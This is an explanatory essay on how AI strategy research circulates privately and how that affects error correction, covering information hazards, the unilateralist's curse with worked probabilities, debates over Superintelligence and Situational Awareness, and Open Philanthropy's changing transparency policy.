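# Private circulation of AI strategy research and its effect on error correction

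## What AI strategy research is and how it circulates in private

AI strategy research is the study of which goals, policies and interventions would make the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence go well. Its questions include whether governments should slow AI development, which organisations a charitable foundation should fund, and how soon AI systems will be able to do most human work. People at foundations, AI companies and research institutes work on these questions, as do some independent writers. They publish some of their work as reports, papers and blog posts. They share other work only with readers they have chosen, or discuss it without writing it down. Private circulation saves authors time and may keep dangerous ideas from spreading, but it also means that fewer people, who tend to resemble one another, can find mistakes.

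Convergence Analysis, a group that studies existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects), defines strategy research in *A Case for Strategy Research* (Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2019) as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". It defines AI strategy as strategy research on reducing existential risk from AI. Strategy research sits in the middle of a hierarchy. Values research is about what is worth wanting, strategy research is about the best plan to reach a given goal, and tactics research is about how to carry out that plan. For instance, if the strategy is to ease the competition around human-level AI, a tactical question would be how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments. Rozendal and colleagues warn that people who don't work out a strategy still act on one, but it is implicit and often wrong. They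 give the example of a naive model in which, when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it.

Other writers define AI strategy research more broadly. *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) describes research that informs interventions "to make AI go better", which would include questions unrelated to human extinction.

Technical AI research studies how to train AI systems, test them and keep them under control. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a talk about a funder's work in the area, Daniel Dewey separates technical from strategic work by the kind of risk each addresses. Misalignment risks concern whether builders can make AI systems that reliably do what their operators want. Strategic risks concern what governments, companies and other powerful players will do once they expect AI to transform the world. For example, measuring whether a model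 follows instructions is technical work, while asking whether publishing the measurement would ease or intensify a race is strategy work. The difference affects how mistakes are caught, because other laboratories can often rerun a technical experiment, but many strategic claims concern events that will happen once, if at all. Checking those claims consists largely of people reading the argument and noticing what is wrong with it.

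### Sign errors, size errors and crucial considerations

Suppose a foundation's staff give an AI company a grant for safety work, expecting the work to do 10 units of good, but it does only 4. The staff have made a size error, which is a mistake about how large an effect is, when something will happen or how likely it is that still gets the direction right. The grant did less good for the money than they expected, but it still did good.

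Now suppose the work does deliver its 10 units, but the money and the foundation's reputation also help the company hire and raise capital. Rivals speed up in response, and the faster race does 15 units of harm. The net effect is 10 − 15 = −5, and the foundation has made a sign error, a mistake about whether an action does good or harm. Doubling a disappointing grant roughly doubles a small benefit, but doubling a grant with the wrong sign doubles the damage, and the foundation will want to do so because it thinks the grant is working.

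In this example, the idea that the grant might speed up the race is a crucial consideration, meaning an idea that would overturn a plan rather than just adjust it if taken into account. Rozendal and colleagues take the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that such ideas can "radically change the expected value of pursuing some high-level sub goal". Their own examples are the realisations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. They also quote Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote that for many key parameters "we are radically uncertain even about their sign".

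The two kinds of error can overlap, because a mistake about the size of one component can flip the sign of the whole. If the staff had considered the race but estimated its harm at 8 units when it was actually 12, they would have expected a net gain of 2 and caused a net loss of 2. A reader who only corrected numbers could have caught that mistake. But if the analysis leaves out the race altogether, checking the benefits more carefully won't reveal the omission, so somebody has to raise it.

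Rozendal and colleagues think strategy research is less likely than direct action to cause harm, because its recommendations are general and far from implementation, which leaves more chances to correct a mistake. That seems right for an essay written for a broad audience, but it is less reassuring for a funder's own analysis, whose readers may approve the grant the same month.

In a real case similar to the grant example, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, made a grant to OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, a series of brief posts on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the relationship drew people to work at OpenAI and helped the company present its product as safe. Its most serious claim is that the grant had substantial negative expected value if it sped up the arrival of advanced AI. Fowler had not found data for a confident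 estimate of OpenAI's value at the time, which would have helped show how much difference the money made. Because the claim depends on whether the grant sped up AI development, the argument identifies a possible sign error but doesn't establish one.

### The channels

The most familiar channel is the restricted online document. A researcher drafts an analysis in Google Docs or a similar tool and sends the link to colleagues, who comment in the margin. The author chooses the readers, though a reader may suggest others. The document often preserves objections beside the sentences they address, but only people with access can see them, and only as long as the owner keeps the file. Nobody else can search for the document or cite it, and most people who might object to it will never learn that it exists.

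Funders' staff write internal memos to recommend for or against a grant, and the organisation decides who reads them, mostly by job. The memo stays in the files and can outlast the employee who wrote it. The public gets a shorter justification, if anything. One of Fowler's complaints about the OpenAI grant was that the published justification appeared to take seriously the idea that open-sourcing human-level AI is compatible with safety. Outsiders can dispute reasoning like this when the funder publishes it, but they can't dispute any further reasons that the staff had and the funder didn't publish.

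AI companies also keep internal plans, such as what they will do as their systems become more capable, or when they would hold back a release. Management chooses the readers, who are often the people who will carry out the plans and who may be bound by confidentiality agreements. The company usually has a record but controls it, so outsiders depend on what the company publishes, what employees disclose and occasionally what a court or legislature can compel.

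AI strategy research also circulates in conversations that nobody writes down. The audience is whoever is in the meeting or at the lunch table, so it depends on who works together and who is friends, rather than on anyone's deliberate choice. No record survives, and the participants may later disagree about what the argument was. Rozendal and colleagues believe that most existential risk researchers have implicit models that would fall short of academic standards if written up, and they urge researchers to write them up anyway.

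An early example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Around 2013, its head at the time wrote in an online discussion that strategy meetings quickly turned to arguments that senior colleagues had known for five years or more but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. He had tried many remedies. One was paying people to talk to the colleagues and write up notes, but this mostly failed unless he did the writing himself, and he was busy running the organisation. In his account, the arguments stayed unwritten because the experts had other work that seemed more valuable and some people hesitated to put their names to half-finished reasoning, rather than because of secrecy.

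### Testimony on how much stays private

In a comment on *A Case for Strategy Research*, Wei Dai, a regular LessWrong contributor who had been posting on AI strategy, reported that someone had recently told him of a "fair bit" of research and discussion on AI strategy, policy and governance happening out of public view, for example in Google documents among people at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University. Dai judged from the post's acknowledgements that its authors were not "plugged in" to those discussions either.

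A co-author of the post calling for more strategy research agreed, adding that the other two co-authors were better connected. This co-author did not know how much explicit strategy research was happening in private, as opposed to people just talking and sharing implicit models, and hoped to find out. The same reply mentioned a "draft-sharing network" as a place for material that carries information hazards, meaning risks of harm from spreading true information.

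Dai's first report was second-hand. He later got access to a sample of the private discussions, which he called small but thought at least somewhat representative. According to his source, such discussions often take a while to become a book or paper, and some are kept private because of worries about hazards. A good deal of private work is therefore on its way to publication, and a count taken on any one day would mix it with work withheld because of hazards.

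Habit probably explains some of the rest. Dai had noticed that people who work on strategy professionally seldom responded to his public posts, and he wondered whether they didn't follow the forums or weren't comfortable discussing strategy openly. Someone replied that both were partly true, and that incentives also mattered because people at FHI or OpenAI already have plenty of contact with others who can give quick feedback. If so, researchers can end up working in private without ever deciding to keep anything secret.

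A second set of remarks followed an essay on effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good and that supports much work on AI risk. In *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, Carla Zoe Cremer (2020) complained that members trust that "secret google documents" passed between leaders contain the information that justifies the movement's priorities. Commenters disagreed about how much people trust these documents. One recalled a fair number of comments to that effect, most of them about "very large documents on AI safety and strategy issues" at OpenAI and MIRI, but added the word "allegedly" and did not claim to have read any of the documents. This is weak evidence that the documents existed, but better evidence that people in the movement believed they did.

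### How *Reframing Superintelligence* became public

The same commenter was glad when such work was published, and gave the example of a study by Eric Drexler, an engineer then at FHI, that had once been "a collection of Google docs". Earlier writing on superintelligence had usually described a single mind pursuing its own goals. Drexler proposed that very capable AI could instead arrive as a range of services, with goal-directed agents as one product among many rather than what drives progress. If he was right, strategists had been preparing for the wrong thing, so his idea may be a crucial consideration.

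A select group could weigh Eric Drexler's argument for reframing AI safety at least a year before the wider field could read it in full. Tobias Baumann notes in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* (2020) that he wrote the summary in 2017 and that it may not match the latest version. Drexler presented the ideas at an effective altruism conference in London in the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). FHI then issued the full text in January 2019 as a technical report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). The reading list in *Comprehensive AI services*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes two later publications, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander from August 2019 and Baumann's summary from May 2020.

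In the 2019 thread, one commenter cited Drexler's report as proof that a non-public process can produce good public results, and doubted that open discussion would ever have led to it. That may be true of how the idea arose, but publication fixed a text that anyone could hold Drexler to. Some four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted the present quite well, although language models had developed far from anything he had anticipated. Readers can check that judgment against what he wrote in 2019 because the report was published rather than kept in a shared folder.

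Drexler's report is also a poor guide to the typical case, since its history is traceable only because it was published. Nobody has measured what share of AI strategy research stays private. A count would need cooperation from the organisations that hold the documents and a rule for handling drafts, memos that overlap with published papers, and conversations. The amount is also hard to infer from results, because a good private analysis might show up only as a grant that a funder never made. Another participant in the 2019 thread tried this approach, asking what signal successful private research would give off. They saw few outliers and concluded that either nobody was doing the research or it was failing. The testimony is also old. FHI closed in 2024 and OpenAI is far larger than it was in 2019, so "a fair bit" describes a field that has since changed.

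## Harms that publishing a strategy analysis could cause

Some researchers keep strategy work private because they think publishing it would do harm. Much of the vocabulary for this worry comes from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). The paper sorts information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information, by how the information travels (for instance, as specific data or as a general idea) and by the kind of damage it does (such as strengthening an enemy or upsetting a social norm).

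Bostrom's "Information Hazards" catalogues the types of harm that information can cause. He does not try to determine how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. Publishing an analysis that fits one of his types could do harm, but its author still has to ask how likely the harm is and what readers would lose if the analysis stayed private.

The term "information hazard" also leaves out the harm caused by publishing false information, such as when a funder publishes a mistaken argument and other funders waste money acting on it.

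### From publication to harm

An idea hazard arises when a general idea is dangerous even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission, which may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. In strategy work, an analyst might realise that a country with a modest lead in AI could use that lead to disable its rivals' defences. If the analyst publishes the idea, an official in a defence ministry might read the paper, the ministry might fund a programme, and a rival might hear of it and start its own. For publication to cause harm in this way, the idea must be new to the official, who must also believe it and have the money to act on it.

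An attention hazard can arise from ideas that are already known. Someone who wants to do damage has many options to search through, and public discussion of the most dangerous ones shortens the search. Bostrom gives the example of a country that talks mostly about defending itself against viral attacks, which may signal to its enemies that viral weapons are promising. In an online debate about secrecy, a commenter who works on biological risks said that al-Qaeda began to explore bioterrorism after learning that the United States was worried about it. Warning about AI poses a similar problem, because a strategist who wants to persuade a government that AI is dangerous usually has to persuade it that AI will be powerful, which is also a reason to build it.

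Publishing can also reveal plans to opponents. Bostrom calls this an enemy hazard when the opponent means harm and a competitiveness hazard when the opponent is merely a rival. If a group that wants a legislature to regulate AI companies published its whole plan, including which legislators it thinks it can win over and which of its own arguments it finds weak, the companies' lobbyists would know whom to lobby and which arguments to attack. Bostrom also suggests that the superpowers may have kept their Cold War postures ambiguous partly because uncertainty about how they would behave in a crisis made some threats more credible. A government that published exactly how it would respond to a rival's AI project would give up that uncertainty. These are good reasons to withhold a list of names or a negotiating position, but much weaker reasons to withhold an essay on whether regulation would help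 at all.

The worry about races fits what Bostrom calls a norm hazard. Some good behaviour depends on people expecting it from one another. People have less reason to be honest when they think corruption is widespread, so even a true report about corruption can make it worse. The same may be true of careful testing by AI developers. A company that expects its rivals to test their systems carefully can do the same without falling behind. If a well-argued analysis convinces it that its rivals are rushing, it may rush too, and the rivals will then have a reason to do what the analysis described.

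A belief that a rival is building a weapon can help start a weapons programme even if it spreads only through private conversation. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. According to the paper, this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

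True information creates an ideological hazard when it could combine with a reader's false beliefs to cause harm. Suppose that advanced AI would give its owner a large military advantage, but nobody yet knows how to control it. A general who learns only about the advantage will want to build the system quickly, while one who also understands the control problem may hesitate. An author could prevent this harm either by saying nothing or by explaining both points, so a hazard isn't always a reason to stay silent.

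Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. His list also includes damage to an author's own reputation, which gives people a reason to keep quiet even when publishing would harm nobody else.

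### Openness about code, forecasts and plans

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) mainly examines what happens when AI developers release their source code and scientific findings. His central concern is that this could tighten the race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front and the leader's margin shrinks.

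A small lead is a problem because making a system safe may take time. Bostrom supposes that a team needs six more months to build and test a control method after the rest of its system works. A team with a year's lead could do this and still be ahead, but a team with a two-month lead would lose its lead to a less careful team. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

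Most strategy research can't tighten a race in this way, because it contains no algorithm that would let a slower team catch up. It could still make more people want to compete, but that is a different, less direct mechanism. Bostrom's views on other kinds of openness are more relevant here. He thinks openness about values, goals and governance is generally welcome, because it helps projects whose aims many people share, and because competitors who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about risks and safety techniques seems to him clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else.

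He has mixed views on openness about capabilities and expected progress. Forecasts would help society prepare and help governments judge when to step in, but they might also make competitors more anxious to win. By this reasoning, an essay about what an AI company should aim for is a much better candidate for publication than an insider's estimate of when the company will reach human-level AI.

Bostrom also considers sharing information only with selected audiences. Technocrats might point to the European debates about genetically modified crops and argue that a discussion among scientific and political elites would be more constructive. Supporters of direct democracy would answer that the matter is too important to leave to programmers, executives and government insiders. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two views. In *Clopen AI*, a response to the openness debate, Krakovna (2016) asks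 which aspects of AI research should be open and reports that the AI safety community is divided. She thinks people are justified in fearing a concentration of the power to build human-level AI and decide its values.

### *Superintelligence* and *Situational Awareness*

Critics have accused two well-known pieces of public strategy writing of speeding up competition. One is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that machines much more intelligent than people would be hard to control, and that the first project to build one might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world. A blog post, *From Technical Goal to Geopolitical Weapon* (2025), claims that Bostrom meant this as a framework for AI safety but policymakers read it as a roadmap to global dominance. It cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark about the power awaiting whoever leads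 in AI. The remark shows that Putin thought AI was important, but not that he took the idea from Bostrom, since heads of government already know that powerful technology brings power.

The book could more plausibly have contributed to a race through OpenAI. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book in August 2014 and co-founded the company at the end of 2015. Bostrom's openness paper quotes Musk's reasoning at the time that the best protection against the misuse of AI was to put it in the hands of as many people as possible. If the book added to Musk's alarm, and that alarm led him to help found a company that intensified competition, then a warning about the dangers of AI did contribute to a race. But Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in January 2014, months before the book came out, so anyone worried about one company controlling AI already had a reason to start a rival.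 The book may have influenced who joined the race and what they said about it, but it is much harder to show that there would have been less of a race without it.

*Situational Awareness* is a long series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published online in June 2024. He argued that human-level AI was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. The series fits the idea of a norm hazard better than *Superintelligence* does, because it urged one side to win. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI. The timing is consistent with the critics' argument, but the commissioners could have reached that view without Aschenbrenner's essays. The United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips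 to China since October 2022, and AI companies were already spending heavily.

Settling either case would require evidence that a particular decision-maker changed plans after reading the work, such as dated internal documents or testimony from officials and investors. Without it, the claim that these works sped up competition is a reasonable suspicion. Even with it, whether they did harm overall would remain uncertain, since both may have persuaded some readers to take safety or security more seriously. Whether speed is harmful also depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom points out that nearly 1% of the population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a great deal if advanced AI arrived sooner and worked well. If future generations count equally, the effect on existential risk matters more. He expects marginal openness to have only a modest effect on speed, and worries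 more about how close the competitors are.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several researchers each have a copy of the same analysis, and any of them could publish it. They all want to do good, but they disagree about whether publishing it would help. The analysis will become public if the most optimistic of them thinks it should, even if the others are right that publishing it would do harm. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

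The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other participant thought the item was worth less. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that one of them has badly overestimated the item's value.

The mathematics is short. Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publishing does harm. Each judge sees V plus a random error d, and publishes if the total is above zero, which happens when d is greater than −V. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, one judge publishes with probability

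p = 1 − F(−V).

If the judges' errors are independent, all N of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose publishing is worth −1 and the judges' errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. F(1) is about 0.84, so a single judge wrongly publishes about 16% of the time. Five judges all hold back with probability 0.84^5, or about 0.42, so at least one publishes 58% of the time. With ten judges, the figure is 82%. This can happen even if no judge is careless or selfish. The curse is weaker when publishing is more clearly harmful. At a value of −2, a single judge wrongly publishes about 2% of the time, and at least one of five does so about 11% of the time.

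Exactly the same thing happens in reverse if every judge has a veto. Let publishing be worth +1. Each judge now wrongly thinks it harmful 16% of the time, and if one objection is enough to stop it, five judges block a useful analysis 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem with the sign reversed, and give the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as an example. In their figures majority voting does well, because one extreme estimate can't decide the matter. For five judges, the formula gives these results:

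| Rule | Harmful analysis (−1) gets out | Useful analysis (+1) stays private |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides alone | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five can publish | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any one of five can veto | 0.01% | 58% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |

The unilateralist's curse is a reason for caution only where any one person can publish, as a researcher who writes alone and posts online often can. If a draft needs the approval of two co-authors, a manager, a funder and a communications officer, any one of them can block it, and asking each of them to be more cautious would make it more likely that work worth publishing is withheld.

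Judges who can't vote can still correct for the curse individually. Bostrom and colleagues advise each person to estimate the initiative's likely value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it less favourably, because only then does a single decision to go ahead make a difference. In a version of the model where the true value is itself uncertain, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two judges should publish only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54. With four judges, the threshold rises to 1. Discussion may also help, but Bostrom and colleagues note that when information is hazardous, the dispute may be about whether to share the details at all. Sending an analysis to thirty people to ask whether it is too dangerous to spread exposes all of them to it.

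In the model, the judges' errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who work together and read the same documents. If all five judges made exactly the same error, they would wrongly publish or withhold 16% of the time, as a single judge would, and no rule for combining their judgments, including a vote, would help. The two mistakes are also equally easy to undo in the model, but in practice an author can publish next year what they withhold today, while it is very hard to withdraw a document that people have copied. This favours waiting when delay does little harm, but a government may make its decision before then.

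Bostrom and colleagues also admit that it is not at all clear that following their advice to conform would have done good in the past, since mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought a leak would be wrong. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to argue that the historical record doesn't support the paper's case for conformity.

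Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures. They add that earlier scholars may have deferred far too much to authority, in which case the unilateralist's curse could have moved them closer to the right amount of independence. Similarly, if AI strategy researchers already publish too little because of habit, lack of time or fear for their reputations, a few who publish unilaterally might improve matters.

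Perhaps the closest historical parallel is from the late 1970s, when staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it. They thought secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, and that ending this was worth the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether the magazine's staff were right.

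### Does public strategy research do harm on balance?

In a 2019 comment on *A Case for Strategy Research*, one participant argued that public strategy work in general probably has negative expected value, because good work will run into information hazards and bad work will create confusion. The commenter expected prudent funders not to want a parallel public discussion.

A co-author of the post replied that the claim that good strategy research always involves hazards was very strong, because strategy covers more than how to deal with other agents. The co-author asked what kinds of hazard the commenter had in mind, such as informing hostile actors or turning public opinion, and whether Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* and the paper on the unilateralist's curse had done more harm than good. The commenter answered that these were public results rather than products of a public process,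 and proposed semi-independent teams that would share some of their work. With this answer, the commenter gave up much of the original claim, because if private groups can publish their results without doing harm, good strategy work doesn't have to stay private. The remaining disagreement is about who sees the early drafts.

The original argument also has a gap. Its conclusion would follow if the hazards of good work were larger than its benefits, but the commenter claimed only that hazards would exist. Suppose that 30% of public analyses are good, that each good one causes 10 units of benefit and 4 of harm, and that each bad one causes 2 units of harm through confusion. The average net benefit per analysis is then 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 2 = +0.4. If the harm from each good analysis rises to 6 units, the average falls to −0.2. These numbers are invented, and nobody in the exchange offered real ones.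 Authors can also do better than the average by publishing the safe analyses and withholding the others. Bad private work causes confusion too, though among fewer people.

Another participant thought that if people could discuss *Superintelligence* in public, they could also discuss the non-hazardous parts of strategy. The co-author thought the hazards were serious but manageable. The co-author also thought more strategy research should be public than private, though he or she admitted to a limited understanding of the subject.

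One commenter in the 2020 discussion of secret Google documents was more sceptical about the danger. They accepted that hazards could justify withholding a document, but thought that outside biology many effective altruists worried far too much and overestimated the effect of one more publication by a little-known researcher. This seems right for most strategy essays. A genetic sequence can be useful to a competent stranger whoever posts it, whereas an argument about government policy has an effect only if someone powerful notices and believes it. The reasoning is less reassuring when the author is prominent or the work introduces a really new idea.

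### How private the documents stay

Withholding an analysis prevents harm only if dangerous readers don't get it anyway. In an online debate about secrecy norms, a commenter who had spent much of their career around secrets argued that groups concerned about existential risk had a romantic view of what secrecy could achieve. Once more than two or three people know something, the commenter argued, secrecy controls how fast it spreads, and anything interesting leaks eventually. Other people may also discover the same idea independently. A determined government could get into a small nonprofit's files, and the idea might then spread quickly within an organisation that has good internal communication. Secrecy would slow the nonprofit's allies more than its opponents, because the allies would hear of the idea slowly and unreliably while everyone negotiated over whom they could tell.

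The other participant in that debate largely agreed that a major government can get what it wants, but pointed out that many capable researchers don't work for governments and can't steal documents. Keeping an idea from them could slow dangerous work considerably. Early nuclear physics offers a precedent. The commenter on biological risks said the discretion of scientists around Leo Szilard helped give the Manhattan Project a decisive lead.

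The two positions are compatible because they concern different readers. Restricting a document is a fairly good way to keep an idea from journalists, students and companies that aren't looking for it, so it is a reasonable precaution against attention hazards. It is a poor way to keep a plan from an intelligence service that wants it, and enemy hazards usually involve that kind of reader. Even a delay can be useful if the author knows what should happen before the idea gets out. An author who withholds a document indefinitely is relying on it never leaking and on nobody else having the same idea.

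## Reputation and the cost of explanation at a major funder

Funders and researchers also keep analysis private because explaining it takes a lot of time and could damage their reputation. The fullest public account comes from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and most of its money comes from the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, later served as its chief executive, and left in 2024. He at first fiercely criticized secretive foundations, then explained publicly why he had changed his mind.

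### From full write-ups to selective sharing

In GiveWell's December 2007 blog post *Transparency, measurement, humility*, Karnofsky attacked large foundations for keeping their data and reasoning confidential, which he called "a gigantic pile of the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He argued that choosing where to give was so hard that even Bill Gates would benefit from more outside perspectives. Commenters replied that Gates already consulted plenty of people, and that an open invitation would attract so much fraud and bad advice that sorting through it might not be worthwhile. Karnofsky conceded that he had overstated the point about Gates and had made too much of feedback compared with another benefit of openness, helping individual donors.

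A little over nine years later, in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* (2017), he described the beliefs behind the attack. He had thought knowledge was widely spread and nobody could predict who would have something useful to say, so the best way to find the truth was to publish as much detail as possible and invite everyone to respond. He had also thought foundations risked little by publishing, because they don't answer to the public.

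By 2014 Karnofsky no longer found foundations' silence puzzling. *Challenges of Transparency* (2014) explains that writing about a grant also means writing about the organisation that receives it. GiveWell let grantees comment on drafts, sometimes negotiated the wording for months, and was reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee very uncomfortable. Staff also checked many pages before publication. Readers tended to test an occasional claim and trust the rest, so a few careless pages could make them doubt everything. Karnofsky still thought transparency was worth the trouble, because drafting improved the staff's thinking, grantees corrected them on key points, and readers trusted conclusions more when they could trace the reasons.

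Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published in-depth write-ups of most grants. It made exceptions to save staff time or when a grantee was uncomfortable, and it wanted these exceptions to be common enough that a short write-up wouldn't look extremely unusual. This protected grantees from suspicion, but it also meant that outsiders couldn't tell whether a write-up was short because of awkward facts about the grant or because staff lacked time.

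Karnofsky's *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (2016) ended the default. He now distinguished between sharing a lot of information and explaining every decision well enough for outsiders to critique it. He thought the second goal suited GiveWell, which advises the public, but not a funder whose mission was to give as effectively as it could. Staff would still write about some grants in detail, but for most others they would list the date, amount and recipient. They would also share more with particular people they trusted to keep it confidential, a practice known as selective disclosure.

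### Why publishing became more expensive

One of Karnofsky's reasons was that a detailed write-up could help people with opposing goals anticipate a grantee's actions. He thought that even the date, amount and recipient of a grant might occasionally reveal tactics or expose staff to harassment. In such cases the funder would generally delay publishing these details until it had decided how to explain the grant.

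He also worried that people could misinterpret work on AI risk and see the funder as alarmist and hostile to technology, or as obsessed with technology. In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* he added that many people quote things in bad faith to get attention, and that many others see only the quotation and never correct their first impression. A bad reputation would make it harder to hire and keep staff and to get access to experts. But if accurate criticism hurt the funder's standing among fair-minded people, he would by default consider the damage deserved.

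Vipul Naik, who had recently drawn attention to the 2007 quotation, complained in the comments that Karnofsky gave no examples of harm. Karnofsky answered that public discourse had done Open Philanthropy little harm, and that its public writing had helped its reputation overall. He was trying to avoid risks he foresaw, so his account is good evidence of what a funder fears, but not of how often it happens. There may have been little harm because he was careful.

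Careless public writing could also damage relations with expert critics. Karnofsky had learned most from a few people who knew a subject well, and an expert who felt misrepresented might stop advising him. He therefore showed drafts to the people he named, without letting them decide what he published, and found that this made him willing to criticise more. A reader pointed out that the practice also makes every criticism more work, especially for people who aren't public figures. Relying on a few critics also gives a funder reason to be tactful about them in public, and any who hope for grants have reason to be tactful about the funder.

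The most concrete burden was writing time. In 2016, two blog posts on why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy took Karnofsky more than 70 hours, plus many other people's time, and they gave only a broad outline of the reasoning. The funder had also changed how it wrote about grants. Programme officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public, so publishing took relatively little extra work. Under the new system, they wrote for colleagues and other staff prepared a separate public version, which saved the grantmakers time but made publication an additional job.

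Much of the time the funder spent on writing was due to fear for its reputation. According to Karnofsky, it had largely managed the risk of being misread on AI, but only by putting significant time and care into what it published. An organisation that worried less about hostile quotation could publish rougher documents with less effort.

Writing an outline for every AI grant today would take roughly a year's work for four or five people. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest of who funds AI safety, counts 226 such grants in Coefficient Giving's public listings for 2025 and estimates that about 70 staff work in the area. At 35 hours each, half of what Karnofsky's two posts took, 226 outlines would take about 7,900 hours. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so it could afford to pay for that work.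 But 35 hours of Karnofsky's time produced only an outline, and the grantmakers who know the reasons for a grant have other grants to investigate.

These problems affect some parts of a document more than others. A background section on how AI systems work is safe to publish, but a page on why a grant might backfire could upset the grantee, offend an expert and give a hostile journalist a quotation. That page is also where a reader would be most likely to spot a mistake about whether the grant would help or harm. For instance, a frank discussion of whether the 2017 grant to OpenAI would speed up an AI race would have been awkward to publish but well worth checking.

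### What Coefficient Giving publishes now

Open Philanthropy continued to list most of its grants after 2016. *Our process for publishing grant pages* described its policy of publishing almost all of them, except where publication would endanger grantees, help their opponents or breach their privacy. From 2023, the funder left individual recipients' names off most pages.

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explained that "Open" in its former name had partly referred to the organisation's unusual transparency. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and even wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. This radical transparency "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. Openness remained one of its four operating values but was no longer the centre of its identity. The announcement also stated that each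 fund would have its own featured grants instead of one centralised database.

According to Coefficient Giving's current policy, *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each fund has a database of the vast majority of grants it has ever made, although the term "featured grants" suggests a smaller selection. New entries usually appear within a few months. Exceptions are rare and mostly concern grantees' safety, privacy or effectiveness. Splitting the grants across databases therefore makes the funder's giving harder to search as a whole, but most of it is still public.

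The funder produced summary pages for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. Their end is a bigger loss for anyone checking the reasoning, and it is unclear how much explanation has replaced them. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* tells grantees to expect basic information about every grant on the website by default, including a broad outline of its purpose and rationale, but the funder's privacy notice mentions only "many grants". Neither document offers a detailed case for and against a grant, which was normal before 2016.

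Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* page gives a general argument for the fund and a count of more than 570 grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin* used the public listings to total about $400 million in AI safety grants for 2025, but had no figure for the funder's nonpublic grants. Outsiders can use such data to notice, for example, that one approach gets far more money than another, but they usually can't see which possible harms the staff considered or why the staff dismissed them.

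### The low yield of public comments

In *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*, Karnofsky wrote that openness had hardly helped him find mistakes. After nearly a decade of publishing detailed reasoning, he struggled to think of a public comment from an unexpected source that had raised an important new consideration and changed the organisation's views. Its views had changed, and critics had raised important new considerations, but those critics were mostly a small group of well-informed people who followed the work closely. Comments from others were often reasonable but familiar, seemingly unreasonable, or hard to understand.

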